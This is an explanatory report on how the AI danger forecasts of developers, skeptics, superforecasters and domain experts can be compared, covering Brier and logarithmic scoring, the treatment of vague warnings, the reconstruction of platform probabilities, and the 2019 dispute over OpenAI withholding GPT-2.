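# AI danger forecasts: the records of developers, skeptics, superforecasters and academic experts compared

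## Whose forecasts are compared, and about what?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned for years that their own systems could soon be dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared that people would misuse the system. Critics called the warning hype, and critics have since said much the same about warnings of election deepfakes (faked video, audio or images), AI-assisted biological weapons and AI-enabled cyberattacks. The companies have kept issuing such warnings. Several of these disputes now have at least partial outcomes, so the two sides' records can be compared.

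Generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasting and researchers in the fields concerned also forecast the same subjects, with less publicity. They often give probabilities with dates, which companies and critics mostly don't do in their public arguments. Probabilities make it possible to check calibration, which is how closely the stated chances match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives many events a 20% chance is well calibrated if about one in five of them occurs.

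### The four groups

A developer is a company that builds frontier AI models, meaning the most capable of their time, or a person who speaks for such a company. Executives and the wider industry do not seem to expect the same future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts who answer forecasting questions every month. Its members include 57 people recruited as AI industry professionals, some of them technical staff at frontier companies. Leaders of those companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel gave an average probability of 23% to the "rapid" scenario that came closest to such claims, and its industry members differed little from its academics. The 23% should be read with caution, because the question asked how the panel itself would describe the world in 2030.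 The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, revised its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected to how it had presented the answer. Even so, a chief executive's warning is poor evidence of what people across the industry expect.

A skeptic is a named critic who said in public, before anyone knew the outcome, that a given danger warning was exaggerated. The label applies to a person's position on one claim, because the same person can doubt some claims about AI and raise the alarm about others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is one of the best-known doubters of AI capability, but he has also warned of AI's dangers. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year. He had agreed on the tasks with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The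 writer jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked the prediction correct. Yet on 16 May 2023 Marcus had testified to the U.S. Senate about the dangers of AI, at the same hearing as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (*Senate Hearing 118-037*, 2023). In *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*, he warned that AI systems would produce persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale and that outsiders would use them to affect American elections. Labeling Marcus a skeptic on every question would credit skeptics with his warning, or blame them for it.

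Superforecasters are generalists who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. They usually qualify by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a U.S. intelligence research agency, or by forecasting very accurately on the public site Good Judgment Open. Murphy and colleagues use the same test. Most superforecasters qualified through the intelligence tournament, which asked about geopolitical events such as elections and border disputes, so their skill may not carry over to machine learning.

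Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus belong with the superforecasters because they also produce numerical forecasts under rules written in advance. Many users assign a probability to a question, and the site combines their answers into a community prediction. But the crowd can lean one way. The website AI Digest ran a related kind of open forecast, a survey on AI progress in 2025, which drew 421 people, mostly through X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of them expected machines that outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. These forecasts were numerical, but they came from a group already worried about AI, so their accuracy doesn't show how accurate superforecasters are.

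The last group, domain experts, consists of researchers and practitioners in the field that a question concerns, such as virologists for a question about viruses or machine-learning researchers for one about model performance. People often move between this group and the developers. Mądry (2023), in *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, told a Senate subcommittee in June 2023, while a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, how AI could erode central tenets of a functioning society. By October he was leading OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses the dangers of the company's models. Stamos (2023), in *Written Statement of Alex Stamos*, advised senators on AI and elections as director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, and drew on his earlier time as chief security officer of Facebook.

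The word "expert" also covers very different amounts of expertise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes one of the superforecasters, Peter McCluskey, who thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with and noticed nobody among them with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small part of the tournament, so his impression may not hold for the experts as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, cautions that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than others in their field, and that their probabilities may be less well calibrated than those of practiced forecasters.

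*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds no empirical basis for giving more weight to either knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting in predictions of when AI will match human intelligence in general. On narrower questions, outcomes have begun to provide some evidence about which matters more.

### Capability, harm and the developer's own ruling

People who disagree about whether a warning "came true" are often arguing about different claims. A capability claim is about what a model can do in a test. A harm claim is that people will use AI, or AI will act, in ways that cause real damage.

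Suppose a company predicts that its next model will write letters that customers cannot tell from their own bank's, and that within a year criminals will use such letters to rob thousands of people. Testers find that the letters do fool customers. A year later, losses to letter fraud have not changed, because banks now telephone customers before releasing any money. The company was right about the capability but wrong about the harm, so both the company and its critics can claim to have been right by quoting only part of the forecast.

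Forecasters distinguish sharply between how capable AI will become and how dangerous it will be. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not, and had them argue for eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their median forecasts. The two sides nearly agreed on capability. The skeptics put a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, on AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the skeptics ended at a 0.12% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by the same year, and the concerned group at 20%. Nine of the eleven "skeptics" were superforecasters and the other two were domain experts, so they overlap with two of the groups defined above. Many of them regarded even their own figures for existential risk as worryingly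 high.

Economic forecasts show a similar split. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts how the American economy would develop. They found that the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would advance.

Some real warnings don't make clear whether they predict a capability or an incident. Brundage said in 2025 that this seemed to be the year AI would have really dangerous capabilities that could cause a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taken literally, this is a claim about capabilities, which a test could confirm without anyone being hurt, but a reader could easily take it as a forecast of the incident itself. jessicata graded it "likely false" because strong evidence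 was lacking, but didn't say which kind of evidence would have counted.

A threshold classification is a developer's decision that its model has reached a danger level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's 2023 framework sorted risks into four areas, with levels from low to critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model could reach "high" by giving people with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help, enough to let them create a threat. The AI Digest survey asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its levels during 2025. Respondents had to judge the models and also guess how the company would behave. Some suspected that OpenAI had reason to understate the danger, though critics who speak of hype suspect it had reason to exaggerate. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, and the survey's question about it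 was left without an answer, as Epoch AI notes.

A ruling of this kind is good evidence of what a developer believed at the time and which safeguards it thought necessary, but it only weakly supports the claim that the developer's warning was right, because the company that gave the warning also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a harmful or risky task with AI than without it, fall between measuring capability and measuring harm. Unlike an exam for a model, they involve real people. But a novice who completes a laboratory procedure under supervision has not harmed anyone, and an attacker would still need materials, secrecy and the intent to cause harm.

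### What each group left on record

The table below shows the main form of record that each of the four groups left before the outcome in six disputed cases. "Number" means a probability or a predicted quantity. "Dated statement" means a dated public warning, denial or ruling, usually without a probability.

| Case | Mainly a dispute about | Developers | Skeptics | Superforecasters and platforms | Domain experts |
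|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | harm | dated statement | dated statement | nothing found | dated statement |
| Election deepfakes | harm | dated statement | dated statement | number, on a few related questions | dated statement |
| Pace of AI progress | capability | dated statement, some numbers | dated statement | number | number |
| Biological knowledge tests | capability, threshold | dated statement | dated statement | number | number |
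| Novice laboratory work | uplift | dated statement | dated statement | number | number |
| Cyberattacks | capability, harm, threshold | dated statement | dated statement | number | dated statement |

Developers and skeptics, whose disagreement prompted the question, seldom gave probabilities. Most of the numerical forecasts come from superforecasters, forecasting platforms and experts, and fewer of them address disputes about harm. For GPT-2 and the election deepfakes, we can therefore judge who was right in substance, but we can hardly judge who was well calibrated.

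No known study scores all four groups on the same questions. Karger and colleagues came closest in design, putting identical questions to employees of AI companies, academic economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. But the study had no separate group of skeptics, and its forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, so they can't be scored yet. It also found that forecasts varied more within each group than between groups, which is a reason to distrust any sweeping verdict on "the experts" or "the industry". LEAP ties pay to accuracy, and its researchers plan to compare its groups as questions come due, but its first report contained no such comparison. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his criticism of AI hype, co-wrote that report, so a skeptic helped design LEAP, although it has no separate category for skeptics.

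Participants in the 2022 tournament answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 that have resolved, including several on AI. It compares superforecasters with domain experts; neither developers nor skeptics took part as groups.

Other records cover the missing groups, but their forecasts don't answer a common question. The collection by jessicata includes company heads, critics and independent researchers, who each predict something different. She calls it a convenience sample and points out that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 as fully correct, but its list includes no other forecasters. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* puts developers, a skeptic of current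 methods, skilled forecasters, Metaculus and a survey of researchers in a single table on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Elon Musk's date is the end of 2026, while the Metaculus community reaches 50% only by 2033. But people define artificial general intelligence in different ways, and the question of when it arrives has not been settled.

Adding up scores from separate lists of forecasts would not make them comparable. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* disputes claims that AI systems now forecast as well as superforecasters, because the newer systems and the humans had answered entirely different questions, at different times and with different information. Comparing a developer with a critic raises the same problem. On a simple count of hits, a person who speaks up only about possible disasters will look reckless, while a person who only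 predicts that nothing dramatic will happen this year can be right nine times in ten and still miss the one event that mattered.

The four groups therefore cannot all be compared in the same way. Superforecasters and experts can be scored against each other on any resolved question that both answered. Each claim by a developer or skeptic has to be identified, dated and classified, then compared with the outcome and with any probability that someone else gave at about the same time.

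## How can a warning be scored against a forecast?

Forecasting researchers mostly use two formulas to compare stated probabilities with what happened. Both require a probability for every event, so somebody has to translate the verbal statements of developers and skeptics into probabilities before scoring them, and that translation can determine who scores better.

### Two scores and ten dangers

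The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, averaged over all the events. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, a test that compares AI systems with human forecasters, write the score for a single event as

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Somebody who knows nothing and says 50% every time gets exactly 0.25.

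The logarithmic score depends only on p, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as ln p, the natural logarithm, which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. Reversing the sign turns it into a penalty,

−ln p

so that lower is better here too. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to something that then failed to happen gave 80% to the actual outcome, and pays −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

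Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The logarithmic and Brier scores are both proper. Simply crediting people with the probability they gave to the right answer is not, as Metaculus shows with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The true chance is about 17%, but somebody who says 17% scores 0.72 on average under this rule, while somebody who says 5% scores 0.80. The rule therefore encourages people to understate the probability of unlikely events. This matters for AI dangers because most of them are unlikely in any one year, and such a rule would favor whoever dismissed them most firmly.

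Suppose three people forecast the same ten dangers and one of the ten occurs. An alarmed forecaster gave each danger a 50% chance, a careful one 10% and a dismissive one 2%. The careful forecaster's squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, for each of the nine dangers that did not occur, and 0.9², or 0.81, for the one that did. The errors total 0.90, so the average is 0.09.

| Forecaster | Probability for each danger | Brier score, all ten | Logarithmic penalty, all ten | Brier score, only the danger that occurred |
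|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Careful | 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Dismissive | 2% | 0.096 | 0.41 | 0.96 |

Over all ten dangers, the careful forecaster does best on both scores. The dismissive forecaster's Brier score is only 7% higher than the careful one's, but the logarithmic penalty is 26% higher. The two scores differ most on the danger that occurred, to which the dismissive forecaster gave 2% and the careful one 10%. The Brier score squares the error, and an error of 0.98 isn't much larger than one of 0.90. The logarithmic penalty depends on the ratio between the probabilities, and 2% is a fifth of 10%, so the dismissive forecaster's penalty is 3.91 and the careful one's is 2.30. Metaculus says it prefers logarithmic scores for this sensitivity below 10% and above 90%, because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences.

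Which forecaster does worst can depend on the score used. If two of the ten dangers had occurred, the alarmed forecaster would have come last on the Brier score (0.25, against 0.19 for the dismissive one), but the dismissive forecaster would have come last on the logarithmic score (0.80, against 0.69). Anyone comparing groups should therefore choose the score before seeing the results, or report both.

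The example also helps to separate calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The careful forecaster is perfectly calibrated: one danger in ten occurred, and the forecast was 10%. Yet none of the three shows any discrimination, because each gave all ten dangers the same number. For forecasters like these, the Brier score splits into two parts:

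q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

where q is the share of the dangers that occurred. The first part is 0.09 for all three. The second part measures poor calibration, and comes to 0.16 for the alarmed forecaster, zero for the careful one and 0.0064 for the dismissive one. So 0.09 is the best score available to anyone who can't tell the ten dangers apart.

A forecaster needs discrimination to do better. One who gave 60% to the danger that occurred and 5% to each of the others would score 0.018. But discrimination alone doesn't guarantee a good score. A forecaster who gave 90% to the danger that occurred and 70% to each of the other nine would have ranked the dangers perfectly, but would score 0.44, far worse than the alarmed forecaster. A company that warns about every new model in the same words shows no discrimination, and neither does a critic who calls every warning hype. Even if one of them is well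 calibrated, nobody could use their statements to decide which danger to prepare for.

### Looking only at the danger that occurred

The last column of the table shows how the same forecasts compare when people check them only after a disaster. The order reverses, with the alarmed forecaster looking best and the careful one looking almost as bad as the dismissive one.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the public tends to judge forecasters only on extreme events, where even the most skillful forecaster will often look bad. They write that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". After the financial crisis of 2007–08, journalists credited the economists who had predicted it with superior foresight in general. In Italy, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary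 manslaughter after they had not warned the public about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

A simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows how strong the effect can be. They generated 10,000 values that were partly predictable and partly random. One simulated forecaster knew the predictable part and used it as well as anyone could. An "extremist" knew the same part but added 2.5 to every forecast, a huge bias when the values have a standard deviation of 1. Over all the values, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among the largest 5% of values, however, the good forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61. The extremist did better there only because a forecast that is always too high lands closer to the truth when the truth is high.

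The same mistake in reverse can favor skeptics. On the nine dangers that did not occur, the dismissive forecaster scores 0.0004, the careful one 0.01 and the alarmed one 0.25. An article that collects failed predictions of doom selects its cases this way, so anyone who had always said "nothing will happen" would look wise.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said, never by what happened. To check a forecaster's 10% forecasts, one counts how many of the events occurred across all of them, including the forgotten ones. For public warnings, the equivalent is to collect every warning a developer issued over some period and every dismissal by a critic, whether or not anyone remembers them. Lerch and colleagues also describe scores that give more weight to extreme outcomes without becoming improper, but these require full probability distributions, which no developer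 or skeptic has published for the disputed cases.

### Turning "could" into a number

A warning that AI "could" or "may" cause some harm, with no probability or date, cannot be proved wrong, because the speaker said only that the harm was possible and it might still happen later. If the harm does occur, the speaker can claim to have foreseen it. A claim that a danger is "hype" is nearly as hard to prove wrong. The critic may think the danger has a 1% chance or a 15% chance, and can point out after a disaster that he never called it impossible.

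In some warnings, "could" describes a capability, which a test can settle, so whoever codes the warnings should separate those out first. For the rest, it helps to look at how people have graded vague predictions before.

In 2022 the research firm Arb graded predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, describes the scale: two points for an unambiguously right prediction, one for an ambiguous case or a near miss, and none for an unambiguously wrong prediction. The scale ignores how sure the writer was. In 1960 Clarke wrote that "we may one day have machines" that build up solid objects in three dimensions, and Arb gave him two points for foreseeing 3D printing. He also wrote that a brain wired to suitable organs "could participate in any conceivable experience", and Arb gave him no points.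 Neither sentence included a date, so Arb set one at 1997, based on the average time horizon of Clarke's dated predictions. The graders treated "may one day" and "could" as "will", which raised Clarke's score for the first prediction and lowered it for the second.

Vague predictions could also earn points. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke remarked that people should start worrying about a higher level of values for military robots. Arb's grader called this "almost too vague to mean anything" but still gave it two points. On Arb's weighted score, which accounts for a prediction's difficulty, subject and time horizon, the robot remark got 0.91 and the 3D-printing prediction 0.94. A claim about television that the grader called "essentially unfalsifiable" received one point, the same as a near miss.

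Grades like these can still be useful for roughly comparing writers. Spicer defends them on that ground, but he calls it inappropriate to apply a Brier score to such predictions. He had an AI model extract and grade predictions from an article by Asimov. Of the ten predictions that matched Arb's, the model gave seven the same grade as Arb did. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that graders can disagree even on a three-point scale.

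Graders with different standards can give the same predictions very different scores. According to a widely repeated claim, the futurist Ray Kurzweil was right 86% of the time. That figure includes 115 of 147 predictions counted as correct and another 12 counted as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. When Luu graded the same list in *futurist predictions*, he got 7%. He found some predictions by other futurists, such as John Naisbitt, too vague to grade. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, a separate evaluation, the graders judged slightly more than 10% of Kurzweil's predictions impossible to decide.

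A fairer method is to give a vague warning a range of probabilities and check whether the ranking stays the same. The table below uses the same ten dangers, one of which occurs. In this example, a company warned that each "could" happen within a fixed period, and a critic's "hype" meant a 2% chance for each. The critic's scores are 0.096 and 0.41, as before.

| "Could" read as | Company's Brier score | Company's logarithmic penalty | Company compared with the critic |
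|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.093 | 0.35 | better on both |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 | better on both |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.36 | worse on Brier, better on logarithmic |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.44 | worse on both |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | worse on both |

The company gets the better Brier score if "could" means anything between 2% and 18%, and the better logarithmic score if it means anything between 2% and about 26%. Nobody can tell from the word alone whether the company meant a probability within those ranges. Publishing a ranking would be misleading in this example because the result depends on how "could" is interpreted.

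With other outcomes, one side would have the better Brier score at every value in the table. That would be the company if three of the ten dangers had occurred, and the critic if none had. The coder has to try a range of values for the critic's word, as for the company's. If "hype" meant 10%, the company could at best tie the critic. The coder also has to try several deadlines for words such as "soon". The record should include who decides whether the event occurred, because a developer that judges whether its own danger thresholds have been crossed is deciding whether its own forecast came true.

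### Recovering what a platform thought

Platforms state their probabilities outright, but the probability shown when a question closes is nearly useless for this purpose. A question such as "Will this happen before the end of the year?" gets easier to answer every day. Suppose one forecaster sees a 10% chance over the whole year, spread evenly, and another sees a 50% chance. If nothing has happened with a month left, the first should say 0.9% and the second 5.6%. On the last day they should say 0.03% and 0.2%, which are almost the same, even though neither has changed their mind about the danger.

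In *ForecastBench*, Karger and colleagues score an AI system's forecast on an unresolved market question against the human crowd's latest probability, because crowds move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. For the same reason, a closing forecast of 1% on a question about elections or cyberattacks mainly reflects news the crowd had already seen. The useful figure for scoring a warning is the crowd's probability on the day the warning was made, which a platform's full forecast history would give directly.

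Without that history, the platform's score can help. For a yes/no question, Metaculus calculates its baseline score at any moment as

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is again the probability given to what actually happened. A 50% forecast gets zero, and certainty in the right answer gets 100. Metaculus then averages the score over the question's whole lifetime, so early forecasts count as much as late ones. If S is the average score, the formula can be run backwards:

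p = 2^(S/100 − 1)

In May 2023, Metaculus opened a question on whether, before 2025, an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 economy. The community forecast closed at 0.5%, and the question resolved no. The community's baseline score of 95.1 corresponds to an average probability of 96.7% for "no". That leaves about 3.3% for the disaster, more than six times the closing forecast.

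The result is an average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities given to the actual outcome, so many different forecast histories lead to the same value. A crowd that forecast 3.3% throughout would have scored 95.1, and so would one that forecast 10% for the first quarter of the period and 1% for the rest. The average can't show what forecasters believed on a given day. It also summarizes the community prediction, which Metaculus describes as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so it reveals little about how far individual forecasters disagreed.

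A larger error can arise when an event happens early. Metaculus sets the score to zero between the resolution and the scheduled closing date and includes those zeros in the average. Suppose the community forecast for a danger stays at 10% and the danger occurs halfway through the period. The score is −232 while the question is live, but the average is −116, which the backward formula turns into 22%, more than twice the actual forecast. Dividing the average by the share of the period before resolution corrects this if the dates are known. The correction matters most for dangers that did occur, since a "no" usually arrives only at the end. Metaculus also counts a forecaster's score as zero before the first prediction, so a late start needs a similar correction.

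Metaculus doesn't accept yes/no forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9%, so forecasters can't record more extreme beliefs. Questions that ask for a date or a quantity use a different scoring formula, and inverting it gives the height of a probability curve instead of the chance of an event. Metaculus also publishes "spot" scores, which cover a single moment, usually when the site first reveals the community prediction. Inverting a spot baseline score gives the exact probability at that moment, apart from rounding, and where one exists it is the better guide to what people thought early on.

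### How few cases there are

All these calculations assume that there are enough events to score. If ten independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the probability that none of them occurs is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Ten warnings in a row without the predicted harm would therefore be very little evidence that 10% was too high.

Researchers commonly treat a result as evidence against a claim when it would occur less than 5% of the time if the claim were true. By that standard, it takes 29 non-events in a row to count against a forecast of 10%, because the probability of 29 is 4.7% (0.9^29), while the probability of 28 is 5.2%. The number needed rises quickly as the stated probability falls.

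| Probability stated for each danger | Non-events in a row needed to count against it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |

So a few years of experience can discredit a forecaster who thinks every danger is as likely as not, but can't show whether 10% or 2% is the better forecast. In the earlier example, one of ten dangers occurred. If each had a 2% chance, at least one would occur 18% of the time, so the single occurrence is weak evidence against the dismissive forecaster. Two would have been strong evidence, since that would happen less than 2% of the time. The single occurrence is stronger evidence against the alarmed forecaster, because if each danger had a 50% chance, one or none would occur only about 1% of the time.

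There are six disputed cases about AI, and some concern how capable models are rather than whether anyone was harmed. Even if all six had been claims about harm and none of the harms had occurred, the result would be compatible with a true probability as high as 39% for each. The six cases also provide less information than six independent ones would, because the speed of model improvement affects biology tests, laboratory help and cyberattacks at once.

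Small samples also make it risky to single out one person who did well. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes soccer forecasting contests in the mathematics department at York. Its author won the first, in 2010, with back-of-the-envelope estimates, but did much worse once other contestants began using data from the sport's governing bodies. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated large contests and found that first place is weaker evidence of top ability than most people would expect, because with many contestants, some of the merely decent ones will be lucky. Thousands of people have made public predictions about AI in what amounts to a less formal contest, so some of the few whom journalists now call prophets may also have been lucky.

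### Precautions, selection and late outcomes

Developers can reasonably object to being marked down for harms that never came, because their warnings may have prevented those harms. People who hear a warning may add safeguards, and a successful warning then looks like a false alarm. Marketing researchers met this problem in the 1990s, when they noticed that a sales forecast can influence which products a company develops. Lerch and colleagues mention that work to distinguish it from their own, and their remedy doesn't solve the problem.

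It helps to read the warning as conditional. A developer who says 50% may mean "if nobody does anything", while a platform's forecasters say 10% after allowing for the precautions they expect. Both could be right if the precautions remove four-fifths of the risk. Before accepting that a warning prevented harm, one should ask what precaution it prompted, whether the precaution was in place in time, and whether the harm was also absent where nobody took it, such as in other countries or with rival models that lacked the safeguard. If it was, prevention is a poor explanation. Without evidence that the warning prevented harm, the case should stay in the record as a non-event, because otherwise no warning could count against the person who gave it. This problem mostly doesn't affect claims about capabilities, because precautions against misuse don't change what a model can do in a test.

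The choice of cases is harder to fix. People remember famous disputes, and a dispute often becomes famous because of how it ended. Luu found that nearly all the futurists he examined had made many predictions and then counted only the successes. To avoid choosing the futurists himself, he started from Wikipedia's list. But everyone on it did badly, so he added several people he remembered as good predictors, which he admits may have introduced bias. The best protection is to set a rule for choosing cases before anyone looks at the outcomes, such as including every danger warning in a company's published model reports for a given year. The six AI cases don't meet that standard because they came to attention as controversies, so a score across them may not hold for warnings in general.

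Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his resolved public bets. Luu attributes this to very conservative predictions and a habit of betting against people who hold unrealistic views, and points out that someone using this method would never predict a large change until it was already very likely. A skeptic who disputes only the most extreme warnings can build a similar record, but it wouldn't show how well the skeptic would have done on the other warnings. A fair comparison would use only questions that both people answered, and would state how many there were.

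Some predicted events happen after the deadline. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020. Britain left at the end of that month, so Caplan won the bet, though most people would say that his opponent had understood something about Europe. Anyone who cares about the substance of a warning will want to give credit for such a near miss, as Kurzweil's supporters did when they counted predictions that were a year or two late as correct.

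Extending the deadline can only help the person who gave the warning, because it gives the harm more time to happen and can't undo a harm that already has. With no limit on the extension, the skeptic can lose but never win. The forecast probability also has to change with the deadline. A danger with a 10% chance each year has a 41% chance over five years, so a company that gets five years for its warning should be scored as if it had forecast 41%. It is fairer to score the claim as stated, then score it again using a later date that was fixed in advance and is the same for everyone. A warning that fails the first test but passes the second was right about the danger and wrong about the timing, which still matters to anyone who had to decide when to pay for precautions.

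## Who was right about GPT-2?

The dispute over GPT-2 is the oldest of the six, so the model's consequences have had the longest time to appear. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, it could continue the passage, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI announced the model on February 14, 2019, and much of the argument that followed was about a claim OpenAI had not made.

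### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse such models: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It introduced the list with "We can also imagine" and gave no dates or probabilities. Its one claim about the present was that new technologies were reducing the cost of fake content and disinformation campaigns.

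OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), along with the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a version about a twelfth of the size. It said it was concerned that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion.

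OpenAI's post did not use the word "dangerous", but most people heard that the company had built an AI "too dangerous to release". *Wired* used the headline "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the *Guardian* told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's representatives later said the company had not known this model to be dangerous but wasn't completely sure it was safe, and was more worried about text generators in general. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the headline "overwrought". In November, the security company Sophos still wrote that GPT-2's creators had initially considered it too dangerous to release.

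Whether OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was right depends on which wording is judged. The company wrote that misuse was possible and that caution might be worthwhile. Calling the model too dangerous to release is a stronger claim, because it predicts serious harm if the model comes out. OpenAI published the full model nine months later, and judged by that stronger claim, its warning failed badly.

### Three separate complaints

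Critics objected to the announcement on several grounds, and later events bear on each of them differently.

Some thought the model was nothing special. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, argued this within days in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He called GPT-2 good work, but a "science-as-usual" advance that any of dozens of laboratories might produce in a month or two, so he couldn't see what OpenAI would achieve by withholding it. He did agree that the technology posed some risk to society, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a program to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

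Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and magazine editor, came closer to disputing the danger itself in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He pointed out that OpenAI's featured story, about unicorns in the Andes, first gave the animals one horn and then four. He wrote that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for a malicious person to use directly. He later corrected the article because he had linked to the wrong page of outputs, and the correct outputs were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on February 19 that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

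Others saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the model as publicity. François Chollet, creator of the Keras deep-learning library, was among those who called it an irresponsible, fear-mongering stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet quoted in a Verge article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019). Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained on February 19 that journalists had seen the large model under embargo but no researcher he knew of had.

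OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, in an email that combined news of GPT-2 with a general argument about the ethics of releasing such systems. That helps explain the headlines, but it doesn't show that the concern was insincere. Lipton thought OpenAI could have both sought publicity and been sincerely concerned. Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, was based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. He found that OpenAI's staff were not confident about GPT-2's risks but expected the field to need a procedure for risky models later. Counting later misuse can't settle whether OpenAI was seeking publicity, because a company can want attention and still be right about a danger.

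Critics said secrecy would harm research without stopping misuse. In a live discussion with OpenAI researchers on This Week in ML and AI, reported by VentureBeat, Anandkumar argued that the policy hurt students and the researchers with the fewest resources, while malicious users could work from ideas that were already public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote in February that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks but nothing like a rigorous assessment. It feared that other companies would follow and that open research would give way to a corporate arms race. The EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until its maker fixes it, because no manufacturer could fix society's vulnerability to convincing fake text and OpenAI had set no date for publication. In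 a post quoted by Packt Hub, AI Village, a community concerned with AI and security, accepted that people should lock up a truly dangerous system, but only after verifying the threat.

### The researchers who took it seriously

On February 15, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, tried to work out who could copy the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated from the size of OpenAI's previous model that training a copy in a month would take about 80 graphics processors. Renting them would cost around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He concluded that withholding the model would give everyone a couple of months to prepare, but would not stop the user he considered most likely, a foreign power trying to influence an election. Howard was "sure it will be used maliciously", but wrote that he did not know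 whether OpenAI should publish it.

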